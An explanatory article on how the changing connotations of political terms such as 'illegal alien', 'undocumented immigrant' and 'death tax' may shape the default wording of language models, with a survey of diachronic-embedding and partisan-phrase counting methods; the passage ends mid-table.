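# How the changing connotations of political words shape what language models treat as neutral wording

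## How a word becomes loaded and how a language model comes to prefer it

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn their vocabulary from text that people wrote over many years. The connotations of political words changed during that time. Some words that both American parties once used are now associated with only one, and at least one official term was dropped and restored within four years. When someone asks a model about a contested subject without using a term for it, the model has to supply one, and that term will match the usage of some speakers and periods better than others.

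American English has at least four labels for immigrants who lack legal status: "illegal alien", "illegal immigrant", "undocumented immigrant" and "unauthorized immigrant". "Undocumented workers are undocumented workers" is a truism, but people could dispute "Undocumented workers are illegal aliens", although both phrases refer to the same group. *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?* (Webson, Chen and colleagues, 2020) starts from a similar pair of sentences. The logician Gottlob Frege used such pairs in 1892 to argue that meaning has two components, here called denotation (what a word refers to) and connotation (the attitudes and associations it carries).

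The four labels refer to nearly the same people, but not exactly. Pew Research Center counted 14 million unauthorized immigrants in the United States in 2023, and about 6 million of them had some protection from deportation, including 2.6 million asylum applicants. Some people in this group held work permits, so "undocumented" describes them poorly. Others entered legally, which makes "illegal" contestable. Researchers have used "unauthorized" for decades and generally prefer it. Choosing among the labels is therefore mostly, but not entirely, a choice of connotation.

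A loaded term is a word or phrase that conveys a judgement about what it names. "Death tax" is a loaded term, while "estate tax", a name for the same levy, is much less loaded. A partisan marker is a word that one party's speakers use much more than the other's, so its use is a clue to the speaker's side. Webson and colleagues used a threshold of 70% of uses coming from a single party to classify a word as highly partisan, and other thresholds did not significantly change their results. Some words are both loaded terms and partisan markers, but not all. If one party talks more about farm subsidies, for example, ordinary agricultural words will become partisan markers even though they convey no judgement.

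Default wording is the term a model chooses when the prompt neither supplies nor asks for a particular one. Whether a default counts as neutral depends on the neutrality baseline, the body of usage (whose, where and when) against which it is judged. For the US immigration agencies of 2022, the ordinary term was "undocumented noncitizen". For Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) in April 2025, it was "illegal alien". Demographers in either year would have written "unauthorized immigrant". Asking the public may not settle what counts as neutral. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) cites a 2018 British survey about the BBC in which 41% of left-wing respondents thought the broadcaster leaned right and 50% of right-wing respondents thought it leaned left.

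### Four ways a label changes

Polite terms can acquire negative connotations. People coin a courteous word for something they feel uneasy about, the unease attaches to the new word, and they coin another. The psychologist Steven Pinker described this process in *The Euphemism Treadmill*, a 1994 New York Times op-ed, citing the shifts from "Negro" to "black" to "African-American", and from "slum" to "ghetto" to "inner city" and, in the Los Angeles Times, back to "slum". Pinker's name for the process stuck, though Wiktionary's *euphemism treadmill* entry traces the idea to Sharon Henderson Taylor's "euphemism cycle" of 1974. Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for How Our Language Evolves* gives the example of an American disability association that had "idiotic and feebleminded" in its name when those were compassionate words, removed them by 1933 after they had become taunts, and had changed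 its name again by 2007.

The immigration labels look like the same treadmill. Kapron-King and Xu (2021), in *A diachronic evaluation of gender asymmetry in euphemism*, compiled 106 pairs of a polite expression and the harsher one it replaces. In one pair, "illegal immigrant" is the polite substitute for "illegal alien". In another, it is the harsh term that "undocumented immigrant" replaces. Both pairs come from a 2017 article, so they reflect how one commentator saw the sequence and don't measure how speakers felt about these phrases.

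A word's connotations can also change when both parties once used it and only one still does. In his 1995 State of the Union address, Bill Clinton, a Democrat, said Americans were right to be "disturbed by the large numbers of illegal aliens entering our country" (reprinted in Fox Business' *Like Trump, Clinton warned of immigration issues in 1995 SOTU*). By Barack Obama's presidency, The Washington Times (2013) observed, "undocumented" had replaced the phrase in these addresses. Jimmy Carter (1977) had already used "undocumented" in his *Undocumented Aliens Message to the Congress*, though with "aliens", the noun Democrats later dropped. Reubens (1978), in *Aliens, jobs, and immigration policy*, remarked that most people called the same group "illegals". Presidential speeches show only the start and end of the change, so they cannot date it among ordinary members of either party.

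Sometimes a word's associations change even though the same people keep using it. "Propaganda" was once a mostly neutral word for spreading any opinion, what people would now call marketing or public relations, but by 1928 Edward Bernays was already trying to restore its reputation. American judges still disagree about "alien", which they have used for foreign nationals since at least 1816. In 2022 a Ninth Circuit opinion objected that the word can suggest "strange", "repugnant" and "hostile". The next year two immigrant judges, Carlos Bea and James Ho, replied that in a statute it carries its statutory definition and no insult. *Cancellation of Policy Memorandum 21-27* (Owen, 2025) quotes both the objection and the reply at length. The hostile senses had been in the dictionary all along, but some judges now thought they mattered in a legal text.

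An institution can also change its term by order. In April 2021 the heads of ICE and Customs and Border Protection told staff to replace "alien" with "noncitizen" or "migrant", and "illegal alien" with "undocumented noncitizen" or "undocumented individual", according to KEYT's *US immigration agencies ordered to end use of terms 'alien' and 'assimilation'*. In January 2025 ICE's new acting director reversed this. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that immigrant advocates find "alien" offensive, while restrictionists point out that it is the word in the Immigration and Nationality Act. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump administration resumes using the word alien to describe noncitizens* lists a further ICE memo, dated 31 March 2025, that told officials to replace "undocumented alien", the phrase Carter used in 1977, with "illegal alien". News organizations issue such orders too,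 as the Associated Press did in 2013 when it dropped "illegal immigrant".

Orders can change a great deal of text quickly, whether or not anyone's attitude has changed, but they also leave many documents untouched. Owen notes that Justice Department indictment templates, and model jury instructions in most federal courts, kept "alien" throughout the years when the immigration courts had banned it. The official record of 2021 to 2025 therefore contains both the old and the new vocabulary.

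### From training text to a default word

Developers build a chat model in two stages, starting with pretraining. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be a piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the word that actually came next more probable. After enough repetitions, continuations that were frequent in similar passages become likely. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, base models reproduce the patterns of their training text indiscriminately. For example, a base model given the opening of a border-enforcement press release will tend to continue in the same register.

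A program that learns what words mean from the words around them picks up connotation along with denotation. Webson and colleagues trained word embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from each word's neighbours, on congressional speeches from 1981 to 2011. The embeddings for "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 means pointing the same way. The researchers then split each embedding in two, training one part to discard information about the speaker's party and the other to keep little else. The similarity rose to 0.98 in the part without party information and fell to about −0.33 in the other. The separation is fragile, because in a version trained on a smaller set of speeches with labels for policy topic, the similarity fell in the first part and rose in the second. Embeddings of this kind are also far simpler than a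 language model, but the party signal was present in word co-occurrence alone.

The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into a chat model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on example requests and good answers. They then train it using ratings of answers. In one method, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that direct preference optimization skips the reward model and raises the probability of preferred answers, while limiting how far the model moves from a fixed reference copy. Because of that limit, where the raters had no view about a word, little moves the model away from the wording it had already learned. Developers may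 also write rules about terminology and train the model to follow them.

Raters seem to have slight preferences among words. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts to the base and chat versions of a small Llama model from Meta and compared the continuations. "Underscore" as a verb went from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model to 124.9 in the chat model, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4. They then asked people in countries where technology companies often recruit raters, mostly in Africa, to choose between pairs of abstracts that differed in how many such words they contained. Participants chose the version with more of them 52.4% of the time. The margin is small, the experiment did not test political labels, and other differences between the two Llama versions could account for part of the shift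 in vocabulary. But a slight preference across a very large number of comparisons may be enough to change a chat model's vocabulary, which would then reflect its raters as well as the people who wrote its training text.

A system prompt, the instructions that a company places before the user's message, can shift the probabilities again. It changes only the text that the model is continuing, not the model's weights. An instruction to use the terminology of US immigration law could be enough to make the model use "alien".

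### Why several decades do not average out

It is tempting to think that a model trained on forty years of argument would settle on something in the middle. One way to see why it need not is to write the probability of a word *w*, given the text so far *c*, as a sum over periods *t*:

P(w | c) = Σₜ P(t | c) × P(w | c, t)

The last factor is how common the word was in such passages in period *t*. The factor before it is how strongly the text so far resembles writing from that period. No model carries out this sum explicitly, but it describes what a good predictor of text from mixed periods would do. The weight on each period depends on how much text that period left behind and on the prompt, so a question phrased in the idiom of 1995 makes the vocabulary of 1995 more likely.

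The sum also gives each term a probability, but a reply has to use one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that "undocumented immigrant" gets 45%, "illegal immigrant" 40% and "unauthorized immigrant" 15%. A model that always picks the most likely term will write "undocumented immigrant" every time. The near-tie between the first two terms does not make it more likely to choose "unauthorized immigrant", the term demographers use.

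In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) measured how far real models concentrate in this way by giving 105 models 96 requests, usually eight times each. When the request was "Name a tree", "oak" made up 95% of the answers. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 63% of responses, compared with the 12% expected if models drew answers in proportion to their frequency in ordinary text. That answer was the category's most frequent word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. People were less uniform than models in the 20 categories with human data, where the top answer made up 36% of people's first responses and 69% of the models' responses.

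Parikh also followed open models whose developers had published a copy after each training stage. The base models already ranked the most common answer first among about six candidates in 56–68% of categories, against 17% by chance. Supervised fine-tuning then made the models give that answer more often. In OLMo 3.1 32B, its share of replies rose from 23% to 54% at this stage and hardly changed afterwards, although some of the rise came from the base model learning to answer questions at all. Asking for something different did not restore the variety. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, durian and rambutan together made up 78% of the answers.

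Trees and fruit have no partisan associations, so political labels might behave differently. The general pattern is also uncertain, because results differ between models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) locates the main loss of diversity at supervised fine-tuning in one line of models and at preference optimization in a sister line. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the text they should match. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that instruction tuning generally made models more certain of their answers, while the variety of their vocabulary rose in some cases and fell in others. Mixed training text is therefore likely to produce a single dominant label, but this has to be checked for each model. Asking a model how usage divides is a poor check, because *Instruction-Tuned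 Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that a model may describe a split in usage correctly and still fail to reproduce it.

### The four links from drift to default

Drift is change over time in a word's meaning, connotation or typical users. For it to shape a model's default wording, four things have to hold:

1. Usage changed among some identifiable group of speakers.
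2. The change is in the training text, in enough quantity to count.
3. The model absorbed it, so that its word probabilities differ with period or speaker.
4. Post-training did not overwrite it.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. ICE's usage changed in 2025, but the memos cannot have influenced a model with a training cutoff (the date after which no text entered its training data) in 2024. Even a later cutoff might not help much if the training data contains far more statutes, old news stories and court opinions than newer documents. A model may have learned the difference, completing a 1995 speech with "illegal aliens" and a 2015 one with "undocumented immigrants", and still give every user the same label because fine-tuning trained it to do so. A default that looks up to date may also come from a developer's written rule rather than from anything the model learned about how usage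 changed.

The speeches and memos about immigration are evidence only about whether usage changed. Webson and colleagues used embeddings to show that party associations can be recovered from political text, which makes it plausible that a chat model absorbs them but doesn't demonstrate that it does. In their experiments on how post-training affects word choice, Juzek and Ward and Parikh used medical prose and everyday nouns rather than political labels. No known study follows a single political term through all four links.

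## Measuring how a political word's meaning has changed

Researchers measure when and how much a phrase such as "illegal aliens" changed its associations by comparing the words that surrounded it in different years across a whole archive. They often cite the linguist J. R. Firth, who argued in 1957 that you know a word by the company it keeps. Diachronic embeddings ("diachronic" means "across time") represent those surrounding words as numbers, so a program can calculate how much a word's associations have changed. The results address only the first of the four links, whether usage changed.

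### From dated text to a distance

Many studies follow a procedure that Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) tested in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*. They cut a dated archive into time slices, in their case decades, and trained a separate embedding model on each. A popular choice of model, the skip-gram version of word2vec, learns to predict which words appear near a given word. It stores one vector (a list of numbers) **w** for each word and another, **c**, for each word in its role as a neighbour. Training adjusts both until

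p(c | w) ∝ exp(**w** · **c**)

roughly matches how often c really appears within a few words of w. Two words that occur in similar surroundings end up with vectors that point in similar directions.

Researchers cannot compare vectors from two slices straight away. Training starts from random numbers and settles only how the words stand in relation to each other. If you turn the whole space, like a map on a table, every coordinate changes and every similarity stays the same. Even two training runs on the same text give entirely different numbers, as Kutuzov, Øvrelid and colleagues (2018) explain in *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts*, a survey of the field. Hamilton and colleagues therefore rotated each space onto the next one, using a technique called orthogonal Procrustes:

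R = argmin ‖Q Wₜ − Wₜ₊₁‖_F, subject to QᵀQ = I

Wₜ is the table of word vectors from slice t, with one column per word. The condition QᵀQ = I restricts Q to rotations and reflections, which do not change the similarities within a slice. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared differences between the two tables. R is therefore the rotation or reflection that brings the shared vocabulary as a whole closest to its later position.

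The last step is to take the cosine distance between a word's rotated old vector x and its new vector y:

distance = 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The result is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. To see how the word's meaning changed, researchers look at its nearest neighbours, the words with the most similar vectors, in each slice.

An invented example with three words, and two numbers per word instead of the usual 50 to 300, shows the steps:

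| Word | Earlier slice | Earlier slice, rotated | Later slice | Distance after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| statute | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| insult | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| alien | (0.96, 0.28) | (−0.28, 0.96) | (−0.80, 0.60) | 0.2 |

Without the rotation, "statute" would appear to have moved by a distance of 1 and "alien" by 1.6. But "statute" and "insult" are equally similar to each other in both slices, and a quarter turn puts both exactly on their later positions. After the turn, only "alien" is in a different position, at a distance of 0.2. In the earlier slice its nearest neighbour was "statute", with a similarity of 0.96, against 0.28 for "insult". In the later slice its nearest neighbour is "insult", with a similarity of 0.80, against 0.60 for "statute". In a real study thousands of shared words determine the rotation, so one word that moved hardly affects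 it.

Hamilton and colleagues tested whether this approach recovers changes that linguists already know about. They used words with a documented history, such as "awful", which moved from "majestic" towards "disgusting", and "broadcast", which once meant scattering seed. For this test they measured whether the similarity of two words rose or fell over the decades, which is simpler and needs no rotation. In the huge Google Books collection, skip-gram got the direction right every time. In a much smaller, balanced corpus of American English, it was right in 87.5% of cases, and only half of the results were statistically significant.

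Looking for unknown changes is harder. Of the ten words that skip-gram ranked as most changed in English fiction between the 1900s and the 1990s, seven had really changed. "Romance" was a false positive caused by advertisements on book covers. In Google Books as a whole, scientific terms dominated the list because the mix of books had changed. In political archives, words can likewise seem to change meaning if press releases make up a growing share of the text, even if every speaker uses them as before.

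### How much of the distance is noise

Hamilton and colleagues used their method to propose two laws. The law of conformity holds that frequent words change more slowly. The law of innovation holds that words with more senses change faster, once frequency is taken into account. In one formula:

Δ(w) ∝ f(w)^β₁ × d(w)^β₂

Δ is the word's displacement from one decade to the next, f is its frequency, and d is the variety of its contexts, a proxy for its number of senses. Across English, French, German and Chinese, the coefficient on frequency, β₁, ranged from −1.24 to −0.30, and the coefficient on variety of contexts, β₂, ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. If the first law, that rarer words change faster, holds for political vocabulary, a rare label such as "undocumented noncitizen" should drift faster than "immigrant" for reasons unrelated to politics.

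In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) tested whether the same patterns would appear in text where no meaning could have changed. They randomly shuffled English fiction from 1900 to 1999 across the decades, so that each "decade" held an even mixture of the whole century. The correlation between a word's frequency and its apparent change was −0.748 in the real decades and −0.747 in the shuffled ones. Frequency alone explained 67% of the variation in apparent change in the real text and 56% in the shuffled text. Adding the number of senses raised these figures only to 68% and 60%. The difference of about 8 percentage points is all that remains for both laws together, so the effects may be real but are far smaller than first reported.

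The cause is sampling. Let x and y be vectors of length 1 for the same word, made from two independent samples of identical usage. The expected squared gap between them, E‖x − y‖², is twice the sum of the variances of their coordinates. It also equals 2 − 2E(x · y), which is twice the expected cosine distance. Therefore

E(distance) = Σ Var(xᵢ)

and this is above zero whenever the vectors vary at all from sample to sample. A rare word gives the program fewer examples, so its vector varies more and the word seems to have changed more. For vectors made of simple word counts, Dubossarsky and colleagues proved that the expected distance falls as frequency rises. For word2vec they only observed a similar pattern. Real change showed up too, since words moved further on average in the real decades than in the shuffled ones.

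An event can reverse the usual relation between a word's frequency and the stability of its meaning. *How COVID-19 Is Changing Our Language* (2021) looked at the thousand most common words on Twitter. Words that were frequent in general tweets from before the pandemic were more stable, as the law of conformity predicts, but words that were frequent in tweets about COVID-19 were less stable. A political crisis might well have the same effect on words that suddenly become common.

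Noise is a particular problem over short periods, which matters because political labels can change within a few years. In *Achieving Semantic Consistency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a word2vec model on each year of the *People's Daily*, the Chinese newspaper, and aligned the models in the usual way. The average similarity of a keyword to its earlier self was 0.746 between 2004 and 2023, and 0.790 between 2021 and 2023. The apparent change between 2021 and 2023 was thus about four-fifths as large as the change over the whole two decades, which is hard to believe of one newspaper's language.

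Zhang and colleagues recommend BERT instead, a small language model that produces a separate vector for each occurrence of a word. Over the same three years, words kept 74% of their ten nearest neighbours with BERT and 26% with word2vec, which tends to find change that did not happen. But the researchers used a single BERT model, trained in advance, for every year. They concede that its stability may hide slow drift, because it processes old and new text using the same learned associations. This is a serious drawback for a study of connotation.

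### Election words in congressional newsletters

The best way to deal with the noise is to measure it and compare. *Frankly Speaking* (Robinette, Barsky and colleagues, October 2026) does this for sixteen election terms in the US Congress, including "integrity", "fraud" and "certification". The researchers used DCInbox, an archive of the official newsletters that members of Congress email to their constituents, and selected 10,420 newsletters about elections, sent between January 2010 and September 2025. They trained one word2vec model per party per year, which gave them 32 embedding spaces. For each year, they rotated the Republican space onto the Democratic one and measured the cosine distance between the two parties' vectors for each term.

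They then estimated a noise floor, the distance that would appear between two models even if usage were identical. For each term and year, they measured the same distance for the 100 words closest to it in frequency that both parties used. A term at the 90th percentile differs more between the parties than 90 of those words, while one near the 50th differs about as much as ordinary vocabulary. Because the comparison words are about as rare as the term, this method removes most of the frequency effect that Dubossarsky and colleagues found.

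Most of the sixteen terms did not stand out. "Election" rose by 15 points between the first three years and the last three, but never passed the 50th percentile. "Integrity" rose by 14 points and "fraud" by 7. "Certification" was the exception, climbing from the 18th percentile to the 72nd. "Illegal" rose by 44 points, but Democrats used it only a seventh as often as Republicans, so its Democratic vectors are unreliable. With sixteen terms and no significance test, one large rise might be due to chance, although "certification" appeared in all sixteen years.

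A term can have a low or middling percentile even if the parties use it quite differently. The percentile only compares the term with 100 words of similar frequency, and Democrats and Republicans may use many of those words differently too. Shuffling the newsletters between the parties, as Dubossarsky and colleagues shuffled text between decades, would give a baseline without this problem.

Robinette and colleagues used a stricter control for the neighbouring words. They split each party's newsletters for a year into random halves, trained a model on each half and counted how many of a term's ten nearest neighbours the two halves shared. They treated the parties as different on a term only if the parties shared fewer neighbours than either party's own two halves did. By this standard, the parties differed on almost every term in almost every year. In 2021, the Democratic neighbours of "ballot"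 included "prepaid", "postage" and "postmarked", while the Republican ones included "harvesting" and "signature verification". In 2024, "election" was close to "polling places open" for Democrats and to "eligible citizens" for Republicans. The parties still had some neighbours in common, such as "registration", which was a neighbour of "voter" for both in 14 of the 16 years.

Some of this difference between the parties comes from phrasing rather than meaning. In 2021, 64% of Republican uses of "integrity" were in the fixed phrase "election integrity", compared with 17% for Democrats, who more often wrote "the integrity of our elections". Some of it may come from how the newsletters were selected. The search terms included "non-citizen voting" and "save act", the name of a Republican bill on proof of citizenship, so newsletters on those subjects were certain to be considered for the collection,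 and both subjects then appeared among the Republican neighbours of "voter". The parties also write about different things, and an embedding cannot separate a difference in topic from a difference in what a word suggests. Still, the gap in "ballot", which one party's newsletters associate with postage and the other's with fraud, looks too large for any of these explanations alone.

The study's evidence on drift within each party is weaker. The average year-to-year distance was 0.53 for Democrats and 0.52 for Republicans, but the researchers calculated no noise floor for these figures, so much of both may come from retraining the models. "Illegal" is the term closest to the immigration labels. In Republican newsletters, its nearest neighbour was "immigrant", "immigration" or "alien" in all sixteen years. The word seemed to move a great deal in Democratic newsletters, probably because there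 were so few examples.

### When two parties never shared a meaning

Comparing parties as well as years can reveal differences in meaning that a timeline would miss. Azarbonyad, Arkut and colleagues (2017), in *Words are Malleable*, trained separate models on Labour and Conservative speeches from the Thatcher years in Britain, drawing on 640,184 speeches. The meaning of "democracy" was stable over time in both parties, but Labour members associated it with freedom and social justice, and Conservatives with unity. The meaning of "moral" changed over time in both parties, but in different ways. A word like "democracy" therefore has no earlier shared usage, at least in that decade, that a writer could use as a neutral baseline.

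Their alignment method differed from Procrustes. They learned a mapping between the two spaces from 813 very common words, such as "the", assuming that these mean the same to everyone. They combined this with a measure of how many of the same neighbours a word had in both spaces. To test the method, they chose 24 words central to the controversies of the period. Out of about 50,000 words, these ranked 462nd on average for instability with the combined measure and 681st with the mapping alone, so the method picks out contested words.

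The method also picks out words that nobody contested. "Noble" ranked near the top because the Conservatives had more aristocratic members, whom colleagues address as "noble Friend". "Space" ranked there because Conservatives talked about space technology and Labour members about living space. After mapping from one party's embedding space to the other's, a word's average similarity to its counterpart was only 0.43. Azarbonyad and colleagues attribute this to real differences in meaning, but the figure is an average over the whole vocabulary, so much of the dissimilarity is more likely due to noise.

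They also tested whether the two laws hold between parties instead of between decades. More frequent words differed less in meaning between parties, with correlations from −0.42 to −0.63 depending on the measure, while the number of senses made little difference. Abstract words differed more than concrete ones. The result for frequency may have the same flaw as the original law, because the test had no shuffled control. The result for abstract words seems more plausible, since politicians argue more about abstract ideas such as fairness than about concrete objects.

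Four political scientists then tried to tell which neighbour list in each pair was Labour's and which was the Conservatives', with the party names removed. They were right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All four got "homosexuality" wrong. The phrase "promoting homosexuality" was typical of Labour speeches, but it also came from Section 28, a Conservative law of 1988 that banned such promotion. An embedding reflects which words occur together and is mostly unaffected by a "not" in front of them.

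### More negative, milder or broader

Cosine distance measures how far a word's meaning has moved but not in which direction, so it can't show whether the word became an insult or became less offensive. In the invented example, "alien" moved by 0.2 towards "insult". If it had moved through the same angle in the opposite direction, its similarity to "insult" would have fallen from 0.28 to −0.35, but the distance would still have been 0.2.

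A small distance also does not mean that speakers agree. When "stolen" entered the newsletters' discussion of elections in 2021, the distance between the parties was near its lowest. Democrats denied that the 2020 election had been stolen, while Republicans either asserted or denied it, so both parties used the same words around the term.

To find out whether a word became more negative, researchers need a separate measure. In *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2024) propose measures of sentiment, breadth and intensity. For sentiment, they average the ratings of the words within five places of the target, on a scale from 1 (unhappy) to 9 (happy). The ratings come from a 2013 list of 13,915 words rated by 1,827 US residents. For intensity, they use similar ratings of how agitated or calm a word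 makes people feel, and count how often a word like "severe" comes before the target. If writers increasingly need to specify "severe" trauma, plain "trauma" has probably become milder.

Baes and colleagues applied these measures to "mental health" and "mental illness", and two weaknesses would carry over to political labels. An unhappy subject lowers the average just as a hostile attitude does, so a sympathetic article about deportation would score as negative. The ratings also come from a single period, so a word whose connotations changed between 1990 and 2013 gets its 2013 score in every year, and one period's judgments become the baseline for neutrality in all the others. A smaller problem is that the list included only about half of the words found near the two terms in general American text.

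Breadth matters for loaded terms because a word can come to cover more things while still expressing the same judgement. The psychologist Nick Haslam calls this "concept creep" when it happens to words for harm. Such words may spread "horizontally" to new kinds of case, as "bullying" spread from schoolchildren to workplaces, or "vertically" to milder ones. This changes the word's denotation, and therefore what a speaker is accusing someone of. For example, "harassment" may mean unwanted sexual approaches in one decade and any unwanted attention in another.

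In *Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology*, Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam (2019) measured whether harm-related words had broadened in meaning, using abstracts from 875 psychology journals. For each decade they sampled 50 sentences containing a word, averaged the vectors of the words around it in each sentence, and calculated how similar these averages were to each other. Lower average similarity indicated a broader meaning. "Addiction", "bullying" and "harassment" had broadened since the 1990s, while "trauma" hardly changed and "prejudice" became somewhat narrower. The neighbours of "addiction" moved from narcotics to gaming and smartphones.

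Later studies by the same group found more examples of concept creep. Vylomova and Haslam (2021), in *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English*, concluded that most of the five concepts they studied had become both broader and milder between 1970 and 2017. In *The semantic inflation of "trauma" in psychology*, Baes, Vylomova and colleagues found that psychologists had come to use "trauma" in less severe contexts. But the evidence for milder meanings is mixed once anxiety, depression, grief and stress are included, and the breadth of "trauma" increased by one measure but stayed the same by another. The trend is well supported for only a few words, mainly in academic psychology, and may not hold for political vocabulary in general.

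Vylomova and Haslam cite survey research in which people with broader concepts of harm tended to be more liberal. If so, how broadly a writer uses "harassment" or "prejudice" may be a clue to the writer's politics, even though both parties use the words.

### More partisan

Webson and colleagues measure party associations directly by splitting embeddings into a denotation part and a connotation part. Small neural networks trained against each other produce the two parts. One network produces the denotation vector, from which one classifier predicts the text's bill or policy topic and another predicts the speaker's party. The network scores better when the first classifier succeeds and the second does no better than chance. Another network does the reverse to produce the connotation vector. A further component checks that the original embedding can still be reconstructed from the two parts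 together, so that neither network can discard meaning.

In congressional speeches labelled by topic, 76% of a highly partisan word's ten nearest neighbours in the ordinary vectors leaned towards the same party as the word, compared with 59% in the denotation part and 98% in the connotation part. When the speeches were labelled by bill, "estate tax" and "death tax" had a similarity of 0.94 in denotation but 0.13 in connotation. The separation between denotation and connotation was much weaker in partisan news articles, where the same pair still had a similarity of 0.87 in connotation.

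When Webson and colleagues trained the networks against a simple classifier to remove party information, the information seemed to be gone, but a more complex classifier could still recover it. In a small search test, the denotation vectors, which were trained to exclude party information, gave a more even mix of left- and right-leaning sources, but the share of relevant articles among the top ten results fell from 78% to 37%.

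This method comes closer to measuring partisanship than a plain distance does, but it treats "connotation" as only the speaker's party or the publisher's leaning. It would not detect that a word had become insulting to both parties. It also does not measure change over time. The researchers pooled three decades of speeches, a period they chose because they expected party associations to stay reasonably consistent within it. That assumption is in doubt for labels such as "illegal alien", and testing it would mean training the networks separately on shorter periods, with much less text for each.

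The distance between two parties' meanings of a word also doesn't reflect how often each party uses it. In the newsletters, Democrats and Republicans wrote "election" almost equally often, 6,569 and 6,884 times, but surrounded it with different words. A phrase could also mean the same thing to both parties but be used almost entirely by one. The distance would then be close to zero even though the phrase was a strong partisan marker, so finding such phrases requires counting how often each party uses them.

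## Measuring which party uses a word, decade by decade

In 2005 Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. A Republican staffer explained that "estate tax" sounds as if it hits only the wealthy, and that the party had to train its members to say "death tax". Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) took these counts from the Congressional Record, the official transcript of debates. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, they used phrases like these to measure which party's language each American newspaper resembled.

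### Partisan phrases in newspapers

Counting is easy once you know which phrases to count. To find partisan phrases among the millions in the transcript, Gentzkow and Shapiro gave each one a chi-square score, a standard measure of how far two groups depart from using something at the same rate:

χ² = N (r d′ − d r′)² / [(r + d)(r + r′)(d + d′)(r′ + d′)]

Here r and d are the numbers of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, r′ and d′ are their uses of all other phrases of the same length, and N is the total. The published formula omits N, which does not affect the ranking because it is the same for every phrase. They dropped phrases that newspapers print very rarely or very often, and kept the 500 two-word and 500 three-word phrases with the highest scores.

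The Republican list included "illegal aliens", "illegal immigration", "war on terror" and "personal accounts". The Democratic list included "minimum wage", "war in Iraq" and "private accounts". A memo by the Republican consultant Frank Luntz had told candidates never to say "private accounts" when discussing changes to Social Security, so at least some of these differences were deliberate. Others, such as "Rosa Parks" on the Democratic list and "Grand Ole Opry" on the Republican one, were just topics of the year and not loaded terms.

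To place a newspaper, they first fitted a line for each phrase p across members of Congress. It related the phrase's share of a member's speech to y, the Republican share of the 2004 presidential vote in the member's constituency, and gave an intercept aₚ and a slope bₚ. They then looked for the value of y that best matched the newspaper's own phrase shares fₚ:

ŷ = Σ bₚ (fₚ − aₚ) / Σ bₚ²

Gentzkow and Shapiro's index estimates how Republican a newspaper's district would be if the newspaper were a member of Congress. Among the 433 newspapers they measured, the Washington Post used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", and the more conservative Washington Times 1.3 times as often. They estimate that 63% of the variation in the index between newspapers is error, and its correlation with readers' own ratings of newspapers was only 0.40.

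They left out one newspaper, the Chicago Defender, because its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. "African American", which Democrats in Congress used far more than Republicans, made up a large share of its partisan phrases. But the Defender is a Black newspaper, and in 2005 "African American" was an ordinary way to refer to its readers, which shows that a strong partisan marker can also be the standard term.

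The index ranks newspapers against each other and, as its creators point out, has no benchmark of unbiased reporting. A middle score means only that a newspaper's phrasing was halfway between the two parties' in one year. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) applies a similar method to text written by language models, so its neutrality baseline also comes from Congress.

### Why simple counts pick the wrong words

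Other ways of ranking words can be badly misleading. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, tried several on Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted one party's rate of use from the other's, "the" came out as a strongly Republican word and "to" as a strongly Democratic one, because small differences in very common words add up. Ratios overstated rare words instead. The odds of a Republican saying a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which is informative, but the ratio for "April" was even higher, at 7.4. Deleting common words does not solve the problem, since it would also remove "her", which matters a good deal in a debate about abortion.

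Their solution was a log-odds score with a Dirichlet prior, which amounts to adding some imaginary speech to each party's total before comparing them:

δ = log[(r + α) / (n_R + α₀ − r − α)] − log[(d + α) / (n_D + α₀ − d − α)]

The totals n_R and n_D are everything each party said. The imaginary sample contains α₀ words, and α is the number of times the word would appear in it at its usual rate. Because both parties get the same addition, a word with few real uses ends up looking less partisan. They then divided the score by its standard error to get a z-score, which also takes account of how much evidence there is:

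z = δ / √[1/(r + α) + 1/(d + α)]

The invented counts below show how much the choice of measure matters. Each party has spoken 100,000 phrases. The prior adds 10,000 more to each, in the proportions found in the two parties' combined speech. The last column, ρ, is the Republican share of a phrase's uses.

| Phrase | Republican uses | Democratic uses | χ² | δ | z | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
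| death tax | 80 | 20 | 36.0 | 1.22 | 5.4 | 0.80 |
| American people | 1,050 | 950 | 5.1 | 0.09 | 2.2 | 0.53 |
| oyster beds | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.04 | 1.2 | 1.00 |

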